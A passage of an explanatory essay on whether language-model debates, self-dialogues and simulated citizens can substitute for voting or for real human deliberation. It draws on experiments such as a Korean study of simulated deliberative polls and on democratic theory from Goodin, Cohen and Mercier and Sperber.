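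p = (a + k)/(a + w + n)

Suppose five identical copies start with counts of 6 and 4, so each believes the right answer with a probability of 0.6. On average, three of their five answers will be right, which gives (6 + 3)/(10 + 5) = 0.6 again. If all five are right, the belief rises to 0.73, and if only one is, it falls to 0.47. These movements cancel out over many debates, which makes the process a martingale. But a vote on the first answers becomes more reliable as copies are added, if their answers are independent and the right one is the most likely.

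The conclusion assumes that the copies are, on average, as likely to be right as the one reading them, that they treat all answers alike, and that they only count answers. The last assumption matters most, because it gives a strong objection the same weight as a careless guess and so leaves out the main reason to expect debate to help. The proof shows that exchanging opinions isn't enough to make debate help, and experiments have to show whether language models do anything more with the arguments.

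Choi and colleagues tested this with five copies of the same model on seven sets of questions. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.1% with one answer, 73.8% after two rounds of the best form of debate, and 76.9% with a simple vote. The gap between debate and voting came from the arithmetic set, where voting scored 99% and debate 76%. On the other six sets, debate averaged 73.4% and voting 73.2%. The average accuracy of the individual copies stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the theory predicts.

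In debates run by Ferreira and colleagues, by contrast, copies changed from wrong to right about twice as often as from right to wrong (7.6% against 4.0% of cases), so individual accuracy improved. The majority vote doesn't necessarily improve as a result, though. If three of five copies are right and the other two then join them, individual accuracy rises from 60% to 100%, but the vote was already right. Copies can improve in this way just by moving towards the majority answer, without assessing any arguments.

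A formal analysis that starts from other assumptions can also favour debate. Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) model debates between language models that assess other text in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, and point out that a majority vote can fail even when individual models have the right answer. But a debate has good reason to overturn the vote only if the minority's argument counts for more than the number of copies that support it.

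### When an exchange is worth having

*Debate or Vote* includes an experiment in which right answers did count for more. Once a copy gave the right answer, the software made it keep that answer for the rest of the debate. On formal logic, accuracy after five rounds rose from 50.0% to 68.3%, but this method works only if the software already has the correct answers. When Choi and colleagues used the majority's answer as a guide instead, debate improved but still didn't beat a simple vote on average.

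The experiment suggests that an exchange will be most useful when something can check its claims. A program can run the code a model has written, and simple arithmetic can show whether an expression equals 24. In the washing machine example, the owner's best line is the proposal to have the bearings checked. If a mechanic finds them worn, that is evidence the model could not have produced by talking to itself for longer.

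Exchange also makes sense when the participants have different information. A copy with the repair manual in its prompt can provide details that another copy couldn't have inferred. Ferreira and colleagues note that, in earlier research, debate succeeded most clearly when the participants had unequal information. Copies given the same prompt don't have this advantage, even if they are assigned different roles.

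Mixing models also helps, but mostly through the vote rather than the debate. Teams of different models overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of copies of the same model. But across 80 teams of three different models, debate was 1.04 points less accurate than a vote among nine independent answers from the same three models. Some teams of weak and middling models did at least 10 points better than their best member, but voting without debate improved those teams' results even more. Debate was significantly better than voting in one arrangement, teams of four models with an extra copy of the weakest, where it gained 2.8 points on exam questions. With so many comparisons, one such result could easily be due to chance.

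Nearly all these experiments used small models, most of them far behind the best models of late 2026. Larger models might make better use of an argument. In Ferreira's study, the largest model, Llama 4 Scout, scored higher on two of the tasks with a debate between very different personas than with a vote (87% against 83%, and 91% against 89%). The researchers treat this result as anecdotal.

### Copies in separate contexts and voices in one text

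The washing machine dialogue is one continuous text, which differs from a debate between copies in ways that partly favour it. It doesn't need several copies to read the same messages, so much of the cost of debate disappears. It also keeps everything in one place. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, explain why this could matter with a result from information theory. Let Y be the right answer, C everything a single model has in its context, and M the messages that a team would write from C. Then:

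I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

I stands for the amount of information one thing carries about another. A message can omit some of the information its writer had about the answer, but it can't add any. If the engineer's copy reports only "risky repair", the owner's copy gets no information about the bearings. In a single text, the earlier reasoning remains available.

Tran and Kiela compared debate with a single chain of reasoning on questions that require combining several facts, giving each the same limit on reasoning tokens. At 1,000 tokens, the single chain averaged 41.8% and debate 38.8%. At 10,000, the averages were 42.6% and 42.0%. Debate sometimes did better, as when Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 47.0% with debate and 41.9% with a single chain on the harder set of questions at 5,000 tokens. But Gemini tended to stop well short of its limit in a single chain, and instructing it to start by considering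 several interpretations raised its single-chain score to 45.5%.

The inequality also assumes that a model uses its whole context perfectly. When the researchers replaced 30% of the words or word pieces in the context with random ones, the single chain still outperformed a team that worked in steps. At 70%, the team did better, perhaps because dividing the work helped filter out the random text. A long self-dialogue full of false starts might create a milder version of this problem.

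A more basic weakness of the continuous text is that it lacks the independent first answers that the copies give in a debate. The model writes the engineer's reply after reading the owner's argument and may imitate it, as the models in *Contextual Drag* did with earlier drafts. This probably raises r in the averaging formula and may also pass the first speaker's bias on to the second, with no vote to compensate. The tests of debate therefore can't show that a continuous self-dialogue is useless, but their gains over a single answer aren't evidence in its favour either, since a vote produced most of them.

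Someone who wants a second opinion from the same model can keep some of both advantages. They can first have the model answer as the engineer in a fresh context, before any text has recommended a repair, and then use that full answer in a later dialogue. They can also run the whole dialogue nine times. If five runs recommend the repair and four recommend the new machine, that split is better evidence of the model's uncertainty than any objection in a single transcript. Even if all nine recommend the repair, they may share a mistake about the bearings.

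## Self-dialogue as a substitute for deliberation among people

Suppose the washing machine is in a laundry room that eight households share. One resident could have a model simulate a meeting of all eight, and it might reach the same decision as a real meeting. The neighbours could still complain that nobody had asked them. Advice about someone's own machine only has to be useful, but for a shared one it also matters what people gain by deliberating with one another and how much of that a model can imitate.

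### What other people contribute

People know things that others don't. Perhaps only the ground-floor neighbour has seen water under the machine. Psychologists study such cases with hidden-profile tasks, in which each member of a group receives some of the facts and the best choice becomes clear only when they pool them. *From Debate to Deliberation* (2026) introduces a structured procedure for discussions among several model instances. In a test on 45 tasks, the procedure did especially well on the hidden-profile ones. In those tasks, though, an experimenter gives the participants their different facts. A model that plays the ground-floor neighbour can't report what the real neighbour saw, though it may make something up.

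People also disagree because they want or have learned different things, and models may disagree for similar reasons. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), discussion among small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google improved the results more than combining their separate answers did. This is more encouraging than the experiments in which voting produced most of the gain. But the finding applies only to models from different families, and a self-dialogue uses one model.

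For political philosophers, deliberation also concerns who gets to decide. In *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy*, Cohen (1989) describes a deliberative democracy as an association whose members govern its affairs by deliberating in public. They take part as equals and focus on the common good, and the process can change what they see as their own interests. Ralston (2010) notes in *Dewey and Goodin on the Value of Monological Deliberation* that Jürgen Habermas took up an older argument that majority voting alone is not a genuine democratic choice. People must first discuss the matter and try to persuade one another. Habermas also held that this discussion must actually take place, because taking part is the best protection against others misrepresenting one's interests.

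The American political scientist James Fishkin put the ideal into practice with the deliberative poll, in which a random sample of citizens answers a survey, receives balanced information, discusses the issue in small groups, and answers the survey again.

The philosopher Cristina Lafont points out that "deliberative" and "democratic" are different properties, and that commitment to one could conflict with commitment to the other. The simulated meeting might be such a case, because it could weigh the reasons more carefully than eight tired neighbours would while giving none of them a say.

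### Goodin's case for imagining other people

The best argument for an imagined exchange comes from democratic theory. The political philosopher Robert Goodin published the article "Democratic Deliberation Within" in 2000 and developed it in a later book. *Democratic Deliberation Within* (2003) distinguishes the "external-collective" side of deliberation, where people talk, from the "internal-reflective" side, where each person weighs the reasons for and against. Internal reflection has to happen even in a meeting, since each participant must eventually make up their own mind. And in a country of millions, a free and equal discussion among everyone affected is impossible.

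Goodin (2003) suggests that citizens imagine themselves in other people's positions and ask what those people would say about a proposal. Ralston quotes the original article's conclusion that the more democratic this private reflection becomes, the less it matters that a large society can't deliberate together. Ralston compares Goodin's idea to John Dewey's account of moral deliberation as a "dramatic rehearsal", in which a person tries out several courses of action in imagination before choosing one.

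Some evidence suggests that private reflection produces much of the change in people's attitudes during deliberation. In *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, Goodin and Niemeyer studied a citizens' jury on an Australian environmental issue. The jurors' attitudes changed more during the information phase, which involved a lot of private reflection, than during the formal discussion. This was only one jury, and the information phase came first, which may partly explain why attitudes changed more then. The jurors were also learning from outside sources, so we can infer little from the result about reflection without new information.

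A model that plays eight neighbours imagines what each of them would say, as Goodin recommends. But Goodin wants every citizen to do this. Each citizen would imagine the others differently, and each would then vote. If a single model imagines everyone, its misunderstanding of the ground-floor neighbour is repeated each time the exercise is run. Neither Goodin nor Dewey meant private reflection to replace discussion.

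### Synthetic deliberation

In *Thinking with Many Minds*, Park, Maciejovsky and Puranam (2025) propose using a language model to simulate a debate that a person would otherwise have to imagine. They call this synthetic deliberation. They argue that imagining a debate unaided is difficult because a person has to keep the viewpoints separate long enough to explore each one, and then combine them. Memory is limited, and people's own opinions influence what they imagine others saying.

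Their formal model places k agents on a landscape of possible solutions. Agent i judges a solution x by its perceived payoff:

πᵢ(x) = Π(x) + βᵢ(x) + εᵢ

Here Π(x) is the solution's real value, βᵢ(x) is the slant of that agent's perspective, and εᵢ is random error. In each round, one agent looks for a better solution near its current position and proposes it. Any other agent j that prefers the proposal to everything near its own position moves part of the way towards it:

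new xⱼ = (1 − α)xⱼ + αxᵢ

The number α sets how strongly the agents influence one another. In an invented example, one neighbour proposes spending £200 on the laundry room, then hears another propose £400 and likes that better. If α is 0.25, the first neighbour moves to £250. If α is 0, the agents don't influence one another, so the first neighbour stays at £200. If α is 1, the first neighbour moves straight to £400 and the group stops exploring the options in between.

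Park and colleagues argue that a language model will have the greatest advantage over unaided imagination when there are many viewpoints, when the problem is complicated and takes many rounds, and when it is unclear whose view is more accurate. They assume "reasonable emulation", meaning that the model can produce a perspective's arguments at least as well as a person could imagine them. This is a fairly weak assumption, because few people could argue convincingly for each of eight neighbours, while a model can write the eighth neighbour's arguments as fully as the first's.

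Reading a dialogue may also be better than imagining one. Park and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Chi, Kang and Yaghmourian in which students learned complex concepts better from videos of a dialogue than from videos of a monologue.

However, these advantages are untested proposals. The only illustration is a chatbot that plays three executives who disagree about investing in green technology. One cares about shareholders, one cares about the environment, and one doubts that the technology works. No experiment compares people who used the chatbot with people who didn't.

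The equations also assume things that would have to be demonstrated for a language model. Each agent in the equations has its own bias, whereas one model writing all the parts may add the same bias to each, and discussion would not remove it. The value of α can also be set directly in the equation, but a prompt can only ask the model to follow it. In earlier experiments, simulated partisans drifted towards the model's own view without being asked to.

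### Why people reason better in company

A theory from psychology gives reason to doubt that imagined opponents are as good as real ones. In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), Mercier and Sperber argue that reasoning evolved mainly to help people persuade others and judge their arguments. If they are right, people will look for support for their own views and be much better at finding faults in someone else's. Kim and colleagues cited this theory in support of their "society of thought".

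The best-known evidence involves the Wason selection task. In one version, people see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7. They must choose which to turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Only about 10% of people get it right alone, but Mercier and Sperber report that groups reached 80%.

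Groups would do somewhat better than individuals if they simply adopted the answer of any member who had solved the problem. But if each person has a 10% chance of solving it, a group of five contains at least one solver only 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵), so this can't easily explain a success rate of 80%. Transcripts show that most members changed their minds only after someone had thoroughly convinced them. In many group experiments, nobody had the right answer at the start, and the members reached it by keeping the correct parts of several wrong ones.

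People reasoning alone are much less demanding of their arguments. When an experimenter presented mock jurors with a different verdict from the one they had reached, nearly all of them could think of arguments against the new verdict. But people who only have to defend their own view seldom think of arguments against it. In a group that already agrees, everyone adds arguments for the shared opinion and nobody examines them, so the opinion tends to get stronger.

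Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, accepts much of this evidence but objects that even if reasoning evolved for argument, people now also use it for reflection and important decisions, so solitary thought can still be useful. Mercier and Sperber's theory also explains human reasoning by its evolution, so it doesn't predict what a language model will do. It is more useful for showing that self-dialogue lacks a participant with its own reason to find flaws. Copies of a model mostly agree unless they are assigned sides, and Mercier and Sperber expect discussion to help least when participants agree.

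### Sincere dissenters and devil's advocates

The obvious remedy is to tell one of the voices to disagree. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether this works among people by comparing sincere dissenters with devil's advocates, who argue for a position because they were asked to.

Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which each participant considered a compensation case and exchanged views with others, whose arguments the researchers had written in advance. On the first ballot, the participant learned that two others also favoured low compensation. A third either agreed, sincerely dissented, or dissented as a devil's advocate at the experimenter's request. Both kinds of dissenter used identical arguments. When participants later listed their thoughts about the case, the devil's advocate seemed mainly to have made them think of more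 support for what they already believed.

In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) measured the number and quality of the solutions people came up with, and varied whether participants knew the devil's advocate's actual opinion. Sincere dissent produced more and better solutions. Varol (2018), summarizing this research for general readers, writes that groups with a devil's advocate did little better at original thinking than groups with no dissenter. In an interview with Behavioral Scientist, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that someone who truly believes something different stimulates other people's thinking, and that one can't really argue with a person who is pretending.

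This is a problem for synthetic deliberation because every dissenter in a self-dialogue is playing a role, and the reader knows it. Park and colleagues cite three of Nemeth's earlier papers on dissent in support of devil's advocacy, but not the 2001 comparison. Sincerity may matter less to a reader who wants a list of considerations than to someone arguing face to face. Still, the arguments in the compensation case were identical word for word, so the right arguments alone did not guarantee the benefit.

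Assigned dissent can still be useful. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complicated planning task and compared devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry, another formal method of dissent. The groups with devil's advocates identified better assumptions but took longer to plan. The method of assigning dissent therefore affects the results, though a real dissenter might have done more.

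### Simulated citizens who answer a survey

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, directly tested whether a simulated public behaves like a real one. They required that the simulated citizens start with opinions like those of the population and influence one another through what they say.

For the first requirement, they took 640 profiles of fictional South Koreans, balanced by sex, age, education and region, and had six models answer eight questions as each person. The questions came from national surveys about the environment and the low birth rate. One was whether protecting the environment should come before economic growth.

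The main model, GPT-6-sol, missed the real survey result by 31 percentage points on average. For example, all of its simulated citizens preferred flexible working to higher parental-leave payments, compared with 61% of real people. The other models missed by 23 to 31 points. Without any profile, GPT-6-sol missed by 41 points. Adding a person's basic characteristics reduced the error to 30 points, and adding a full life story did not reduce it further.

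The simulated citizens were also too alike. On three of the original questions, two real people of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same two options 4 to 8% of the time, while two simulated ones did so 46 to 47% of the time. When real groups differed, such as older and younger people, GPT-6-sol got the direction of the difference right in only 49 of 110 comparisons. In the laundry room, eight simulated neighbours with different ages and jobs could all want the same thing.

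### Debates in which nobody hears anybody

The researchers next put the simulated citizens in groups of six, with three on each side of a question. Each citizen spoke once per round for three rounds and could read everything said so far. Before the debate and after every round, the researchers asked each citizen to choose a side and kept the answer out of the conversation.

With GPT-6-sol, about half of the group members changed sides, in many groups because the three on one side joined the other three. The final majority usually took the side that most of the 640 simulated citizens had chosen in the survey. On most questions, groups that began unanimous on either side also ended close to where the balanced groups did.

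To find out what the exchange contributed, Jang and colleagues repeated the debates as sealed monologues, in which each participant saw only its own earlier turns. Betz's simulation had no such control. In five of the six models, the groups ended in nearly the same place as in the debates, with an average difference of less than half a participant out of six. On whether the environment should come before growth, an average of 5.70 of the six GPT-6-sol participants finished in favour, whether or not they saw the others' turns. When they answered the survey repeatedly without speaking, only 16% of their answers changed and the groups stayed almost evenly split. So most of the movement occurred only when participants spoke, but it did not depend on their seeing what the others said.

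The other participants did have a small effect. The final counts of individual groups differed between debate and monologue by 0.32 participants more than between two runs of the monologue. Most of this difference came from the one question on which GPT-6-sol's citizens were divided, whether to rely on penalties or voluntary efforts to solve environmental problems. Discussion may matter more when the model has no strong leaning, though one question isn't enough to establish that.

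Adding a single line to the first prompt to remind participants which side they supported also reduced the share who changed sides, from 48% to zero in GPT-6-sol and to between 1 and 15% in the other models. In a further test, GPT-6-sol participants opened by arguing for their side, and none of them abandoned it. They were staying consistent with their own words. When their own turns were hidden as they answered the survey, 47% changed sides, while hiding one ally's turns made no difference.

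### What the transcripts look like

These debates would probably impress readers. Two other language models scored every turn on the quality of its reasons, concern for the common good, respect for others, and whether it answered an earlier point. By the third round, 94% of turns answered an earlier point, up from 70% in the first. The participants also nearly doubled the number of reasons they gave.

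But the scores did not measure whether any participant had changed its mind. The table compares ordinary GPT-6-sol debates with debates in which every participant was held to a position already stated or argued.

| Measure | Debates where 47% changed sides | Debates where nobody did |
|---|---|---|
| Justification (0–3) | 1.94 | 1.98 |
| Common good (0–2) | 1.31 | 1.24 |
| Respect (0–2) | 1.25 | 1.95 |
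| Answers an earlier point (0–1) | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Participants giving reasons for both sides | 61% | 86% |

Sealed monologues also scored slightly higher than debates on the first three measures. Small differences mean little here, because even two human raters hardly agreed about justification (0.19, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They agreed better about respect (0.64), the measure with the largest gap in the table. This suggests that a participant who will never give way can still be very respectful.

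A debate may be good even if no one changes their mind. But the sealed monologues show that a participant's change of mind in these debates is poor evidence that the other participants persuaded it.

### The Shin-Kori test

In 2017, South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The organizers surveyed the panel before it received information, again after presentations and study materials, and finally after a three-day session. Jang and colleagues built 498 simulated participants from the records of people who had answered the first survey, which included their age, sex, province, occupation and party. The simulated participants read short summaries of both sides and then debated in groups of six. The table gives the percentage in favour of resuming construction among those who chose a side.

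| | Before information | After information | After debate | After sealed monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

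The real panel recommended resuming construction, but all six simulations ended with a majority for halting it, even though every model gave the correct outcome when asked directly. Giving the reactors a fictional name moved none of the results more than two points closer to the real one.

Where two groups in the real survey differed by more than five points, the models correctly identified the more favourable one in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons, far better than on the other policy questions. But knowing which group is more favourable is not enough to predict the overall result, and the models' estimates for individual groups were off by 10 to 32 points on average.

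The simulations would also have to reproduce a change that the panel's steady figures don't show. The share of the panel who were undecided fell from 35.8% to 3.3%, while the balance between the two sides stayed about the same.

Reminding the simulated participants of their real counterparts' initial answers brought the final shares closer to the panel's, mostly because the simulated participants took whichever side the prompt gave them. The simulated deliberation therefore contributed little to the improvement.

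### The same argument under different names

Jang and colleagues also showed each simulated Shin-Kori participant a statement arguing against its current position. They kept the wording the same but attributed it to the participant's own previous turn, an expert, another participant, or nobody. The table gives the percentage that switched sides.

| Model | Another participant | Expert | No label | Own previous turn |
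|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-sol | 18.1 | 33.5 | 74.5 | 92.6 |
| GPT-6-luna | 57.0 | 76.3 | 91.0 | 91.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 19.5 | 41.6 | 43.0 | 90.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 9.8 | 21.5 | 37.3 | 82.7 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18.7 | 14.7 | 36.1 | 80.7 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 11.2 | 16.3 | 42.4 | 84.9 |

Between 81% and 93% switched when the statement appeared to be their own, although they had never made it. In every model, an argument had less influence when it was attributed to another participant than when it was attributed to no one.

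The high figures in the last column may not reflect persuasion. If a prompt includes a participant's argument for halting construction, followed by a question about its position, "halt" is the consistent way to continue the text. Jang and colleagues leave open whether the effect comes from consistency, from a kind of self-persuasion, or from the model treating the statement as an instruction. It is also reasonable to discount other people's arguments somewhat, since a stranger in a group might be wrong. But in Mercier and Sperber's account, human groups are useful because people scrutinize each other's arguments, which makes up for their leniency with their own. The pattern here is the opposite, since participants mostly disregard what the others say.

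When a model writes a dialogue with itself in a single text, it isn't obvious whether it treats an objection from one speaker, such as an engineer, as its own words or as someone else's. An experimenter could test this by keeping the objection the same and changing only the speaker's name.

### Limits of the Korean study

The models ran with reasoning switched off, so they couldn't work through an argument before replying. The results may differ for models that reason at length. The debates covered three policy areas in one country. Six participants with three short turns each are a poor match for a three-day event with experts, moderators and time for questions. The reading material in the Shin-Kori test was two summaries of about 340 Korean characters each. A failure to reproduce the panel's opinions could therefore come partly from the short debate and limited reading material rather than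 from the participants.

That excuse applies less to the sealed monologues, each of which had the same length and profiles as its matching debate. It doesn't apply to the opening survey, which took place before any discussion.

### Helping one person think

A resident preparing for the laundry-room meeting doesn't need accurate copies of the neighbours. If a simulated neighbour asks who will pay when the repaired machine breaks down again, the question is worth considering even if no real neighbour would have asked it. Self-dialogue used this way should be judged by whether it improves the person's thinking.

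Jang and colleagues suggest using simulated deliberation to bring out arguments and viewpoints for people to judge, because the participants produced varied reasons for both sides. They haven't shown that this works, since their surveys measured opinions and they had nothing to compare the arguments with. Because the transcripts are long, they also propose displays that would let readers see the positions at a glance, trace how a reason developed and compare runs.

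Their results suggest that the best setup for this purpose may simulate persuasion poorly. Debates with fixed positions contained reasons for both sides more often than debates in which people changed their positions. If sealed monologues justify their views as well as debates do, asking for each viewpoint separately might be enough. A fair test would give some people a dialogue, others the same arguments as a plain list, and others nothing, then check which considerations they noticed and how they decided.

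Park and colleagues warn that some users may accept a convincing simulation without keeping a view of their own, and that others may dismiss an uncomfortable objection as a computer error. The second reaction resembles how participants responded to Nemeth's devil's advocates.

### Predicting a public

A council that wants to know how residents would react to a proposal needs a simulation that matches their real opinions, including how much people of the same age or sex differ, and that changes when real people would change. The six models did not meet this standard, but better models or better data could correct the failure. For instance, the simulated groups of Chuang and colleagues converged far less after training on transcripts of real discussions.

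A correct final percentage would not be enough to show that the simulation works, since it could come from knowledge of the outcome, from a prompt that supplies the starting positions, or from luck. The fictional reactor name and the sealed monologues are therefore useful checks, and anyone relying on such a forecast should want them repeated on a poll held after the model's training ended.

### Deciding for a public

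A simulation could pass every test, predict that 59.2% of the panel will favour resuming construction, and still lack the panel's authority. Pettit, in *The Two Roles of Deliberation in Democracy*, connects democracy with people's equally shared control over their rulers, and an accurate forecast gives people no control. A resident near the reactors also couldn't learn from the forecast why her objection failed. People who take part in such panels often learn about the issue and become more confident about politics, and a simulation would not give them these benefits.

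Elected governments already decide many things without asking the public, and a good simulation might inform them better than an ordinary poll. That is a reason to use simulations to advise politicians, who can lose office if they follow bad advice, but not to let simulations make the decisions, because simulated citizens can't be held accountable. Jang and colleagues say in their ethics statement that their results are a reason not to let simulated participants stand in for a public in policy decisions.

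Language models can also help people deliberate while leaving the decision to them. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that mediates among people who disagree on social and political issues. The participants supply the views, and the model helps them find what they have in common. In the laundry room example, the residents could read a simulated debate and still hold their meeting, where the ground-floor neighbour could tell them about the water.
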